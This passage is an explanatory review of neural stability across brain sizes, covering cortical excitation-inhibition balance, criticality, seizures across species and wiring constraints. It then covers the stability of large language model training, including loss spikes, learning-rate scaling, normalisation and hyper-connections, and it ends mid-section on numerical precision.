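In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues recorded from inside neurons in the part of living rats' cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers. They estimated that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 more among the neurons it connects to. If each of those led to another 28, there would be almost 22,000 new spikes in the third round, and the whole cortex would soon be firing.

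That doesn't happen, so something must cancel nearly all of the growth. *Functional mechanisms underlie the emergence of a diverse range of plasticity phenomena* explains that in a stable population each spike leads, on balance, to one further spike. Wilting and Priesemann's estimate of 0.98 is close to one. Inhibition probably accounts for most of the difference between 28 and 0.98. An extra spike excites some inhibitory neurons, and their own extra spikes prevent spikes elsewhere. The 28 would then be the number of spikes gained among the first neuron's targets, and 0.98 the number left after subtracting the spikes prevented.

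Removing as many spikes as were added doesn't restore the original pattern, because different neurons now fire at different times. London and colleagues calculated that this makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus. They concluded that the cortex probably signals through firing rates rather than exact spike timing, because precise timing would require very large, fast events, which they rarely saw. Reading a firing rate takes more time or more neurons than reading a single spike, so the cortex trades some speed or efficiency for its strong feedback.

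The noise is less of a problem when the cortex receives a clear signal. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) found that, in a detailed simulation of rat cortex, the random release of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries signals across synapses, quickly made the network's activity chaotic. But weak input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, could briefly overcome the chaos and make spike times reliable. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings from mice feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of spikes came within milliseconds of a touch, and responses often varied as little as is theoretically possible.

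The cortex can't suppress every small disturbance, because some are useful. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations between the in- and out-degree of connectivity* discusses an experiment showing that rodents can detect the electrical stimulation of a single cortical neuron. A small signal therefore has to get through without setting off the whole network.

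A seizure is a failure of this control. *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex* explains that recurrent excitation makes a network hyperactive if excitatory synapses outweigh inhibitory ones, and that the network falls silent if inhibition dominates. Drugs that block inhibition can cause seizures, and drugs that strengthen it can stop them. The margin of stability seems small. Wilting and Priesemann use time steps of 4 milliseconds, so if the number of spikes each spike triggers rose from 0.98 to 1.01 on average, activity would grow about twelvefold every second until something stopped it.

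### Balancing excitation and inhibition

In 1996, Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky showed how a large network can have strong excitation without running away. Suppose a neuron has K excitatory inputs and K inhibitory ones, and each input has a 10% chance of firing in a short period. Each spike moves the neuron's voltage up or down by J, on a scale where the neuron fires at 1. Total excitation then averages 0.1KJ. Inhibition cancels this average, but independent fluctuations remain, with a standard deviation of

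J·√(0.18K)

The table compares three ways of setting J that give the same result at 100 inputs.

| Strength of each synapse | Total excitation, 100 inputs | Total excitation, 10,000 inputs | Fluctuation, 100 inputs | Fluctuation, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| 1/√K | 1 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 10/K | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.042 |

The fluctuations soon become much larger than the threshold if synapses keep the same strength. If synapses instead weaken as 1/√K, the fluctuations stay the same size, so neurons continue to fire irregularly, as real cortical neurons do. *Scalability of Asynchronous Networks Is Limited by One-to-One Mapping between Effective Connectivity and Correlations* points out that the network can also stay balanced when synapses weaken as 1/K, but irregular firing then generally requires varying input from outside the network.

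Under the 1/√K rule, inhibition still has to cancel a large amount of excitation, but the network can do this without fine-tuning. If the excitatory neurons fire 10% more often, a neuron with 10,000 excitatory inputs receives extra excitation equal to its whole threshold. Inhibitory neurons also receive extra excitation, so they fire more and push activity back down. As the number of inputs grows, the same percentage imbalance has a larger effect, but the correction also gets stronger.

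According to *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding*, this kind of balance requires sparse, random connections and strong enough inhibition. How strong depends on how many inhibitory neurons there are. In a model by the neuroscientist Nicolas Brunel, the two sides balance when

inhibitory weight = excitatory weight × (excitatory neurons / inhibitory neurons)

If 80% of neurons are excitatory, each inhibitory synapse has to be four times as strong as each excitatory one.

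Weakening synapses as 1/√K keeps May's quantity constant, so a network can grow without becoming unstable by his criterion. Such a network doesn't satisfy the stricter condition of Nozari and Cortés, which requires the excitatory neurons to be stable by themselves. It depends more on inhibition as each neuron gains inputs. In the table, the excitation that inhibition has to oppose is equal to the threshold at 100 inputs and ten times the threshold at 10,000, so a failure of inhibition becomes more serious as the network grows.

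### Circuits that only inhibition keeps stable

Inhibition can stabilize a group of neurons that would run away without it. Let E be the activity of an excitatory group and I the activity of an inhibitory group, both measured from their resting levels, and suppose that

rate of change of E = −E + 2E − 2I

rate of change of I = −I + 2E − I

The first term in each line is the group's own decay. Without the inhibitory group, E would grow, because it feeds back on itself with a weight of 2 and decays at a rate of 1. With the inhibitory group, both eigenvalues have a real part of −0.5, so disturbances die away after some oscillation.

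This works only if inhibition is fast enough. If the inhibitory group takes more than twice as long to respond as the excitatory group, the pair becomes unstable, even with the same weights. Longer delays in the loop have a similar effect, so a larger brain that relied on distant inhibitory neurons would have trouble staying stable. Most inhibitory neurons in the cortex act on nearby neurons, which keeps these loops short in brains of any size.

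In such a circuit, a steady extra input of 0.1 to the inhibitory group eventually lowers that group's activity by 0.05. The inhibitory group fires more at first, which reduces the excitatory group's activity by 0.1. The inhibitory group then loses more input from the excitatory group than the extra input added. In this two-group model, extra input lowers the inhibitory group's activity only if the excitatory group would be unstable on its own, so experimenters can use this effect to recognise circuits of this kind.

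### How synapses adjust

Learning constantly disturbs the balance. When two neurons are often active together, the synapses between them tend to get stronger, which makes them even more likely to be active together. Homeostatic plasticity counteracts this by keeping activity near a target.

One form of it is synaptic scaling, which Turrigiano, Leslie and Desai (1998), in *Activity-dependent scaling of quantal amplitude in neocortical neurons*, reported in the cortex. As *Erasing Synapses in Sleep* describes it, a drop in activity strengthens all of a neuron's synapses and a rise weakens them, while their relative strengths stay the same. A simple rule for a synapse of weight w is

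rate of change of w = −a·w·(C − target)

where C is the level of calcium in the neuron, which tracks its recent firing, and a sets the speed of adjustment. *The interplay between homeostatic synaptic scaling and homeostatic structural plasticity maintains the robust firing rate of neural networks* (2025) uses a rule of this form. Because each change is proportional to w, three synapses with weights of 1, 2 and 4 might become 0.5, 1 and 2. The neuron gets less excitation in total but keeps what it has learned about which inputs matter.

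Synaptic scaling takes hours or days, so it can't stop a seizure that spreads within seconds. Because scaling is a feedback loop, it would overshoot if it adjusted synapses much faster than the neuron could measure its own activity. The brain therefore needs fast inhibition for sudden disturbances and slow scaling for lasting ones.

Barral and Reyes (2016), in *Synaptic scaling rule preserves excitatory-inhibitory balance and salient neuronal network dynamics*, tested whether neurons weaken their synapses as the theory of balance requires. They grew networks of mouse neurons in culture, measured connection strength and used light to stimulate chosen neurons in precise patterns. As the number of connections, K, increased, synaptic strength fell at close to the ideal rate of 1/√K. Excitation and inhibition stayed in balance, and responses varied less from trial to trial during stimulation,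 as they do in living brains.

This is good evidence that neurons can make the adjustment by themselves, since nobody had designed these networks and no animal was using them. A simulation of visual cortex in *Optimal synaptic scaling emerges from Hebbian learning rules in balanced networks* (Sadeh, Gleeson and Silver, 2017) suggests how they might do it. Its excitatory and inhibitory synapses changed according to the activity of the neurons they joined, and their weights fell as 1/K^0.6. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in inputs makes each synapse about 16 times weaker, compared with 10 times under the ideal rule.

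The cultures are the strongest evidence so far for the objection that connections can weaken as a network grows. But they were small networks from a single species, so they don't show whether synapses follow the same rule across species, over a much larger range of brain sizes.

### Living near a critical point

A network in which each spike leads to exactly one more is at a critical point, on the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that grows. In *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?*, Hengen and Shew (2025) argue that development, learning and homeostasis all move healthy brains towards this boundary, because many kinds of information processing work best there. Their review includes a meta-analysis of 143 datasets from work going back to 2003.

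Much of the evidence comes from neuronal avalanches, bursts of activity that spread from neuron to neuron. At a critical point, avalanche sizes follow a power law, so there is no typical size. Researchers first saw this in slices of rat cortex and have since reported it in living rats, monkeys and humans, according to *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality*.

A power law alone proves little, because it can also arise from random noise, as Hengen acknowledges in WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019). Hengen's group uses a stricter test. Suppose the probability of an avalanche of size S falls as S^(−a), the probability of one that lasts a time T falls as T^(−b), and the average size of an avalanche that lasts a time T grows as T^c. At a critical point, these exponents should satisfy

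c = (b−1)/(a−1)

In the simplest branching process, a is 1.5 and b is 2, so c should be 2. Noise is less likely to produce three exponents that fit together than to produce a single power law.

Quanta Magazine (2019) reported that researchers studying anaesthetised rats found a critical point between synchronised and largely incoherent firing. If the brain is near a critical point, it may be this one rather than the one between quiet and runaway activity, in which case the brain need not be close to a seizure.

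Wilting and Priesemann's estimates suggest that the cortex stays slightly on the stable side of the critical point. At their median estimate of 0.98, one external spike leads to about 50 spikes in total, whereas at the critical point the total would have no limit. Quanta Magazine's *Brains May Teeter Near Their Tipping Point* (2018) describes a similar view among physicists, that brains work best near the critical point but not exactly at it.

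The dispute continues partly because researchers measure the distance from criticality in many ways. *Defining and measuring proximity to criticality based on univariate time series* (2026) calls the existing methods a "zoo of ad hoc tools" and proposes a formal definition to replace them. Erdi and Ribeiro (2026), in *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, still describe the idea as influential but debated.

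The argument about size depends more on whether the distance from the critical point changes with brain size. Wilting and Priesemann found gains close to 1 in rats, cats and monkeys, even though a monkey's brain is many times larger than a rat's. This suggests that gain stays about the same in larger brains, but 21 experiments are too few to rule out a small trend, and near the critical point a small change in gain makes a large difference.

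### Seizures in different species

If larger brains were harder to control, they might have more seizures. No survey seems to have compared seizure rates across many species using a single method, so this prediction remains largely untested.

The available evidence doesn't suggest that brain size is the main cause of seizures. Some strains of fruit fly have seizures after a sudden jolt, although a fly's brain has fewer than 200,000 neurons. Epilepsy is a common brain disease in dogs, whose brains are much smaller than ours. In people, epilepsy most often begins in early childhood or old age, not in young adulthood, when the brain is at or near its largest.

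Epilepsy rates are hard to compare across species because cases in animals are easily missed. People can describe a strange sensation or a lapse of attention that turns out to be a seizure, but owners and keepers usually notice only convulsions. If they miss two out of three affected animals, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.33%, so missed cases alone could account for a threefold difference between species. Wild animals that have seizures may also die before anybody sees them. Samples of large, rare species are also small. If 1% of elephants had epilepsy, a group of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no cases.

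Some dog breeds are much more prone to epilepsy than others because breeders have concentrated the genes responsible, and laboratory mouse strains also differ widely. A comparison of dogs with mice might therefore give opposite answers depending on the breed and strain. Lifespan also affects the comparison, because longer-lived animals have more time to develop a tumour or suffer a head injury that causes seizures.

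Equal seizure rates in small and large brains wouldn't settle the question either, because evolution could have given larger brains stronger controls, the compensation described in premise 2. Researchers would also need to know how much of the brain those controls occupy.

### Inhibition in mice and humans

In *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex*, Loomba, Straehle and colleagues (2022) used electron microscopes to trace the connections in small pieces of cortex from five mice, one macaque and two humans. Human cortex has about a thousand times as many neurons as mouse cortex, so if larger brains were much harder to keep stable, the human samples might have shown a clear shift towards inhibition.

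Interneurons, most of which are inhibitory, made up a share of neurons about 2.5 times as large in humans as in mice. Yet Loomba and colleagues found no matching increase in the proportion of inhibitory synapses on pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons. Instead, the interneurons connected more to one another. Loomba describes an "almost ten-fold expansion" of this network in Neuroscience News' *Silence for Thought*.

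More inhibitory neurons don't necessarily restrain activity more strongly, because two inhibitory neurons that silence each other form a positive feedback loop, as in Fee's decision-making circuit. The larger interneuron network may therefore do something other than prevent runaway activity.

By Brunel's formula, weaker inhibitory synapses could keep the basic balance between excitation and inhibition the same when there are more interneurons per pyramidal cell. *Of mice and men* (2025) describes model networks of the upper layers of the cortex, built from measured cell densities and shapes. The mouse network had 2,724 interneurons and 14,377 pyramidal cells, and the human network had 4,503 and 10,621. The formula implies that each inhibitory synapse would need to be about 5.3 times as strong as an excitatory one in the mouse network, but only 2.4 times as strong in the human one. The effect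 would be similar if each interneuron made fewer connections to pyramidal cells.

Brain size may not explain the difference. The interneuron pool was also larger in the macaque, whose brain weighs about 95 grams, compared with 1,350 grams for a human. That fits a difference between primates and rodents better than a steady change with size. Mice and humans also resemble each other in many ways. Wong, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing mouse and human brains*, discuss another set of recordings and call the patterns of inhibitory connections in the two species "strikingly similar".

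### Efficiency and robustness in monkeys and humans

A brain could also become more capable by becoming less reliable. In *A Tradeoff in the Neural Code across Regions and Species* (2019), Pryluk, Kfir and colleagues looked for this trade-off in the activity of 747 neurons in five macaques and in seven people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The neurons were in the amygdala, which is important for emotion and responses to danger, and the cingulate cortex, which is involved in decisions and flexible learning.

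They defined efficiency as the variety of a neuron's spike patterns divided by the greatest variety possible at the same firing rate. Suppose a neuron fires in half of all short time bins. If it fires at random, two bins in a row can hold four equally likely patterns, which carry 2 bits. If it always fires in both bins or in neither, only two patterns are possible, which carry 1 bit, so its efficiency is 50%. The real neurons had efficiencies of about 90% to 98%.

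Robustness meant that neurons fired in synchrony and used similar patterns, so a later stage could respond quickly without depending on any one neuron. Human neurons were more efficient but less robust than monkey neurons in both the amygdala and the cingulate cortex. In both species, the cingulate cortex was more efficient but less robust than the amygdala. Pryluk and colleagues suggest that evolution traded reliability for flexibility and that this may have made humans more vulnerable to mental illness.

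The result resembles premise 4, but robustness here means redundancy, not stability, which would mean that disturbances die away. The two can conflict, because neurons that fire in synchrony can back each other up, but groups of neurons also fire in close synchrony during a seizure. Less synchrony in humans might mean that their networks have less redundancy, or that they are further from runaway activity.

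The subjects being compared also differed greatly. The monkeys learned to associate sounds or pictures with smells, or made visual choices for a reward, while the patients watched short films and recalled them. Pryluk and colleagues showed that their results held with and without external stimuli, and that fewer than 6% of the human recordings came from the places where seizures began. But they compared only two species, which differ in much more than size.

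A follow-up shows that the same trade-off can occur within a single brain. Cipollini, Londei and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness in three cortical areas*, compared three parts of the prefrontal cortex in two macaques, using 522 neurons from each part. The two areas that probably evolved later were more efficient, and neurons in the older area were more strongly correlated. The balance between efficiency and robustness may therefore depend more on what an area does than on the size of the whole brain.

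### Energy, birth and wiring

Large brains have disadvantages that can explain why brains aren't larger without any appeal to stability. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. If a brain two and a half times as large used as much energy per gram, the whole body would need 30% more energy at rest. Schoenemann notes that larger brains also take longer to mature, and Barras (2024) writes in New Scientist that babies with large brains are difficult to deliver.

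In *Evolution of the human brain*, Hofman doubts that these are the final limits. The heart and blood vessels could evolve to deliver more blood, which carries heat away from the brain, and Hofman cites calculations that heat and energy alone are unlikely to stop growth before the brain is at least ten times its present size. More of the brain's growth could also take place after birth. These arguments are about what is physically possible, but an animal that can't find 30% more food won't evolve the larger brain, even if its circulation could support one.

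The constraint imposed by wiring is harder to avoid. Communication accounts for about 80% of the energy used by the human cortex, according to Fox. Doubling the width of an axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's signals, doubles its energy use but makes it only about 40% faster. To carry a signal twice as far in the same time, an axon has to be four times as wide, and because it is also twice as long, it takes up 32 times the volume. If the axon is coated with myelin, speed rises roughly in proportion to width, so it needs only eight times the volume, the same factor by which a brain grows when its length, width and height all double.

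Larger brains save space by making a smaller fraction of the possible connections. Hofman estimates that the human cortex has three times as many processing units as a rhesus monkey's and six times as many long fibres. Keeping the same connectance would have required nine times as many fibres as in the monkey. Each human unit still has about twice as many long connections, so by May's criterion the typical connection strength would have to fall by about 29% to leave stability unchanged. This adjustment is modest compared with those in the cultures and simulations.

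The missing connections may matter more for intelligence than for stability. Fox describes brain-imaging work by Martijn van den Heuvel, who found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. In a group of 29 people, Edward Bullmore's team found that those with the most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory. These are correlations within one species, but they suggest that removing a brain's long connections would reduce cognitive ability.

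Smaller neurons would sit closer together, but noise prevents them from shrinking much further. Neurons make electrical pulses, called spikes, with ion channels, tiny valves that heat can open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one opening by accident has no effect, but in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide it can set off a spike. Fox reports estimates by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues that the thinnest axons in the brain already produce about six false spikes per second, and would produce more than 100 if slightly thinner. Noise therefore limits how many neurons fit into a given volume, even if it doesn't accumulate as neurons are added.

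### Hofman's estimate of 3,500 cubic centimetres

Hofman estimates that a brain of the human type would reach its maximum processing power at about 3,500 cm³, two to three times its present size. The estimate comes from how grey and white matter increase with brain volume, V, across monkeys, apes and humans. Grey matter grows as V^0.985 and white matter as V^1.241. Each time the brain doubles in volume, grey matter also roughly doubles, but white matter becomes 2.36 times as large.

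The cortex and its wiring therefore take up a growing share of the brain. The volume left for everything else, including the cerebellum and brain stem, rises to a maximum of 366 cm³ when the brain reaches 3,575 cm³. In larger brains this remaining volume shrinks, reaching zero at about 8,750 cm³. Hofman reasons that a brain larger than 3,575 cm³ would be worse at integrating information, despite its larger cortex.

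The estimate is weakest where it infers processing power from volume. By the same growth rates, a brain expanding from 3,575 to 5,000 cm³ would gain about 39% more grey matter and lose only about 9% of the volume outside the cortex and its wiring. Hofman's model can't show which change matters more, because it includes no measure of what a brain can do. It also extends a trend far beyond the largest primate brain and assumes the same basic design. A new arrangement of connections, or a smaller share of white matter, would move the peak.

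Two other calculations cited in the review gave similar figures. Folding lets a large cortex fit into the skull, but all its fibres must pass through the openings at the base of the folds. John Prothero and John Sundsten calculated that the total area of these openings would be greatest at a brain volume of 2,800 cm³. In a model by Peter Cochrane and colleagues that includes the speed of signals in axons and the number of connections, the human brain performs 20% to 30% below the best possible level, which it would reach at about twice its present size. All three calculations assume the brain's existing design, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. But they do predict a definite useful size, which most versions of the argument do not.

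In all three, the limit comes from space and delay, not runaway activity. They therefore support premise 4 only if space and delay count as drawbacks of connecting more units. Laughlin expects no hard limit and told Fox that "you just have a law of diminishing returns".

### Elephants and whales

An elephant's brain weighs about 5 kg, well past Hofman's peak, and a sperm whale's is larger still. Hofman's growth rates come from primates, so these brains don't refute his estimate, but they show that a mammal's brain can be more than three times as large as a human's and still work for decades. If feedback becomes uncontrollable at some size, that size is larger than any brain that has evolved on land, at least for brains built and connected like an elephant's.

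Elephants and whales have large brains but aren't obviously more intelligent than humans, and we don't need premise 2 or premise 3 to explain why. Fox cites the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth, who thinks intelligence depends mainly on the number of neurons in the cortex and the speed of their signals. Elephants and whales pack their neurons much less densely than primates do, so their brains contain fewer neurons than their size suggests, and signals have further to travel.

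In primates, doubling the brain's mass roughly doubles the number of neurons, but in rodents it adds only about 60%. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing about 45 kg, according to Fox. Volume is therefore a poor measure of how many neurons a brain has, and a useful brain size in cubic centimetres for one group of animals can't be applied to another.

Elephants and whales would be more informative if researchers could measure the stability of their brains directly. This would require knowing how many inputs each cortical neuron has, how strong the synapses are and how many further spikes one spike triggers. Researchers could then compare these measurements with the same ones from mice, monkeys and humans to check whether synapses weaken enough as brains grow to keep activity stable, and whether larger brains run closer to the critical point. Nobody seems to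 have made this comparison.

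## Stability in training large artificial networks

Engineers can read every weight and signal in an artificial network, so they can take measurements that nobody has made in elephants and whales. They can also train small and large networks of the same design. Although a large language model is usually feedforward while processing a single token, its many layers and the feedback loop of its training can each make signals grow out of control.

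### Depth as repeated gain

If each of L layers has a gain of g, together they multiply a signal by g^L. Over 100 layers, a gain of 1.1 makes the signal about 14,000 times as large, and a gain of 0.9 reduces it to about 0.00003 of its original size. The signal stays within a factor of ten of its original size only if the average gain is between about 0.977 and 1.023. For 1,000 layers, the range is ten times narrower.

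The same multiplication affects the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each weight would change the error. A computer calculates it layer by layer, from last to first. If the gradient vanishes on the way, the early layers barely learn, and if it explodes, their weights change far too much. Bengio and colleagues found that recurrent networks have the same problem over many time steps.

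Developers first choose random starting weights, scaled to the number of inputs each unit receives. If a unit adds up n independent inputs, each with variance v, through random weights with variance s², its output has variance n·s²·v. Setting s² to 1/n gives the output the same variance as each input, and the same adjustment keeps May's quantity constant. A unit with 10,000 inputs then starts with weights typically about 0.01 in size. But training changes the weights, so the gain can drift away from 1.

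Residual connections give more lasting protection. They carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output:

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l))

Here x(l) is the signal entering layer l, and F is the function that layer computes. Even if F were zero in every layer, the signal would reach the last layer unchanged, and the gradient would reach the first. If 100 layers each add an independent contribution as large as the original signal, the variance becomes 101 times as large, so the signal grows about tenfold instead of 14,000-fold.

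This works only if the layers' contributions don't grow with the signal. If every layer added 10% of its input, the gain would be 1.1 again. Normalisation prevents this by rescaling the signal before the layer uses it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six language models by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes a common version that divides each number in the signal by the root mean square of all of them. The numbers 3 and 4 become 0.85 and 1.13, and so do 300 and 400. Like synaptic scaling, normalisation preserves the proportions between signals, but it acts immediately instead of over hours.

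### Learning rates for wider and deeper networks

A learning rate (the step size η in the earlier formula) that suits a small network can be too high for a large one. With the usual training methods, each weight changes by roughly the same amount at every step, however many inputs a unit has. The effects of the random starting weights partly cancel, but the changes all push the output in the direction that reduces the error, so doubling the number of inputs doubles the change in the output.

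A set of rules called μP adjusts for a network's width by making the learning rate for most weights inversely proportional to it. If 0.01 works for layers of 256 units, the rate for layers of 4,096 units is 0.000625. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced the method of using μP to tune a small model and transfer the settings to a large one, which saves developers from repeating expensive training runs. The settings transferred well between networks of different widths, but less reliably between different depths in one common type of network. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) noted that nobody had established whether the transfer worked for very large models.

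*Don't be lazy* (2025) extends the rules to depth with a method called CompleteP, which divides each layer's contribution by L^α, where L is the number of layers and α is 1. If the contributions were independent, their total would grow as √L, and an α of 0.5 would keep it constant. If training makes them line up, the total grows as L, and α has to be 1. In experiments that started from settings tuned on a two-layer network, the best learning rate shifted with depth under the older rules and under an α of 0.5.

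Good scaling rules can make models of different sizes train in much the same way. The K2 Team scaled the learning rate and other settings together for four models with about 4 to 36 billion parameters, and trained them all on the same 22 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* reports that the four loss curves were nearly identical after each was divided by its final value.

### Why the best learning rates are close to failure

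A single weight with a gain of 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c is the sharpness of the error curve, learns fastest when η is 1/c. Learning becomes unstable at twice that rate. A network has many weights, and its error surface bends much more sharply in some directions than in others. The sharpest direction limits the learning rate, and the flattest determines how long training takes.

Suppose c is 100 in the steepest direction and 1 in the flattest:

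| Learning rate | Gain in the steepest direction | Steps to halve the error in the flattest direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 138 |
| 0.019 | −0.9 | 36 |
| 0.021 | −1.1, so training fails | 33 |

The best rate in this example is 0.0198, just below the limit of 0.02. Normalisation and better training methods can reduce the difference between directions, but they rarely remove it.

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *Neural network training makes beautiful fractals*, mapped where training fails by repeatedly training the same small network with different learning rates for its two layers. The fastest successful runs were close to the boundary between success and failure. This boundary was a fractal, with new detail at every magnification up to the limit of the computer's numerical precision, so a tiny change in a learning rate near it could determine whether training succeeded.

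The network had only 16 hidden units, so small models can be near instability too. Developers often choose to train near instability because it is faster. When a large run becomes unstable, the cause may therefore be too high a learning rate rather than the model's size.

### Problems first noticed in large models

Before 2023, several teams reported that large models became unstable with settings that had worked for small ones. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced two of these instabilities in small models by raising the learning rate.

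A language model gives every possible next token a score, takes the exponential of each score, and divides each result by their total, Z, to get probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scores can drift without affecting the loss at first. When Google trained PaLM, a 2022 language model, it added a small penalty proportional to (log Z)² to prevent this drift. Wortsman and colleagues saw the drift in a model with only 2.4 million parameters, and the same penalty stopped it.

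The other problem involved attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. The model computes an attention score for two tokens by multiplying a "query" from one by a "key" from the other. If the scores grow too large, nearly all the attention goes to a single token and training can fail. Researchers had seen this in an image model with 22 billion parameters. In the small models, training began to fail at lower learning rates as the models grew. Normalising the queries and keys allowed a model with 1.2 billion parameters to train at a learning rate of 0.3, far above the usual range.

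Even with this remedy, larger models were more sensitive to the choice of learning rate, and adding layers increased the sensitivity faster than widening them. These experiments are some of the best evidence for premise 2 from artificial networks, because growth made training less stable when the settings stayed the same. They also show that engineers can predict some instabilities. Wortsman and colleagues used the trend in small models to correctly predict that a larger one would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. But they studied slow failures, not loss spikes, which can be harder to predict.

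### Models with a trillion parameters

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports training a model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. In this mixture-of-experts model, layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. About 32 billion parameters are active for each token.

The developers, the Kimi Team, used an efficient training method called Muon, which made attention scores more likely to explode. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the largest scores soon exceeded 1,000. The team's solution, MuonClip, checks the scores after every training step. If the largest score S in one part of the attention mechanism exceeds 100, MuonClip multiplies the query and key weights there by √(100/S). For a score of 400, it would halve both sets of weights, bringing the score back to 100.

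Only a few parts of the attention mechanism needed this correction. In the full run, the largest scores quickly reached the cap of 100, stayed there for about 30% of training, and then fell without further adjustment. In smaller tests, the correction didn't reduce performance. This kind of instability could therefore be corrected with little downside, even in a model with a trillion parameters.

Hyper-connections, a different design, brought back the problem of repeated gain. An ordinary residual network has one stream of signals running from the first layer to the last. Hyper-connections widen it into several parallel streams, which each layer mixes using a learned table of weights. The effects of these tables multiply from layer to layer. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this amplification in a model with 27 billion parameters and four streams at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI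 company. In the worst case, the combined tables amplified signals about 3,000-fold, and the loss jumped around training step 12,000. An average gain of about 1.08 per layer would produce such amplification over 100 layers.

The researchers then required every table to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. If two streams carry signals of 1 and 3 and each keeps 90% of its own signal and takes 10% of the other's, they become 1.2 and 2.8. Repeated averaging can't produce a signal larger than the largest input, so depth no longer causes growth. Because the computer finds the tables only approximately, the measured peak was about 1.6 instead of 1.

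The restriction added 6.7% to training time. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model scored 51.0 with the restriction, 48.9 without it, and 43.8 with ordinary residual connections. Although unstable, the unrestricted model finished training and did better than the ordinary one. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that the restriction limits what the tables can express, and proposes a looser one. But in Xie and colleagues' experiments, making the network stable improved its results on most tests.

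DeepSeek used this design in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), training still had loss spikes. Engineers could return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the spike, but the spikes came back. The spikes coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, and the mechanism that assigns tokens to experts seemed to make these values worse.

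Two remedies worked. One limits the size of certain signals inside the experts. The other assigns tokens to experts using weights from some steps earlier, which separates the assignment from the latest changes in the rest of the network. The second remedy makes training about 20% slower while it is on, but the system turns it on only for a period after a spike, so the overall slowdown was negligible. Its success is surprising because delay usually makes feedback less stable. DeepSeek's engineers can't fully explain why either remedy works.

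Spikes can also have simpler causes. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes in a coding model's training to unusually repetitive text, such as a single token repeated throughout a long passage.

### Six models with the same spike detector

Developers define spikes differently, which makes their reports hard to compare. The K2 Team applied one definition to all six of its models, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. It also counted rollbacks, in which training returned to a point more than 250 steps earlier. The next table uses the counts in *K2-Horizon*. The last column corrects for the larger amount of text the biggest model processed at each step.

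| Model (parameters) | Rollbacks | Per 100,000 steps | Per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3.7 billion | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 7 billion | 43 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 32 billion | 13 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 375 billion (mixture of experts), first phase | 29 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| 375 billion (mixture of experts), second phase | 11 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

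The largest model was the least stable, but instability did not increase steadily with size. The models with 7 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the same batches of text in the same order, and the smaller one needed more than three times as many rollbacks. The models with 3.7 and 36 billion parameters also shared their batches, but the larger one needed more rollbacks. In its second phase, the largest model needed fewer rollbacks per token than the 7-billion model. The largest model's data and design differed from those of the smaller models, so the table can't isolate the effect of size.

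The learning rate may explain when spikes happened. The 0.9-billion model's learning rate fell during training, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of the run. The other models kept the highest rate throughout, and only 43% to 67% of their spikes came that early.

Restarting from an earlier step does not always get training past a loss spike. Near step 199,555 of the largest model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Engineers resumed from step 199,500, and the loss jumped again at almost the same place. Going back to step 196,000 got training past that point, but new spikes soon followed. Engineers then resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before going back to step 200,000 worked. The size of the gradient was almost no help in predicting spikes until the last ten steps, when the spike may already have begun.

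These problems wasted a limited amount of training. If all 40 rollbacks had been as deep as the deepest in their phase, they would have discarded about 164,000 steps, compared with the 450,000 that produced the final model. The true number must be lower, although shorter restarts added to it. The extra size was still useful. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 375-billion-parameter model scored 82.6 after its main training, compared with 80.3 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 75.7 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

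### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and developers reduce it further because shorter numbers save memory and time. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. To cover a wider range, small blocks of numbers share a scale factor, but then one extreme value can cause much smaller values in its block to be rounded to zero. In a common 4-bit format, a block scaled to hold values up to 60 has 5 as its smallest positive value, so 0.2 becomes 0.

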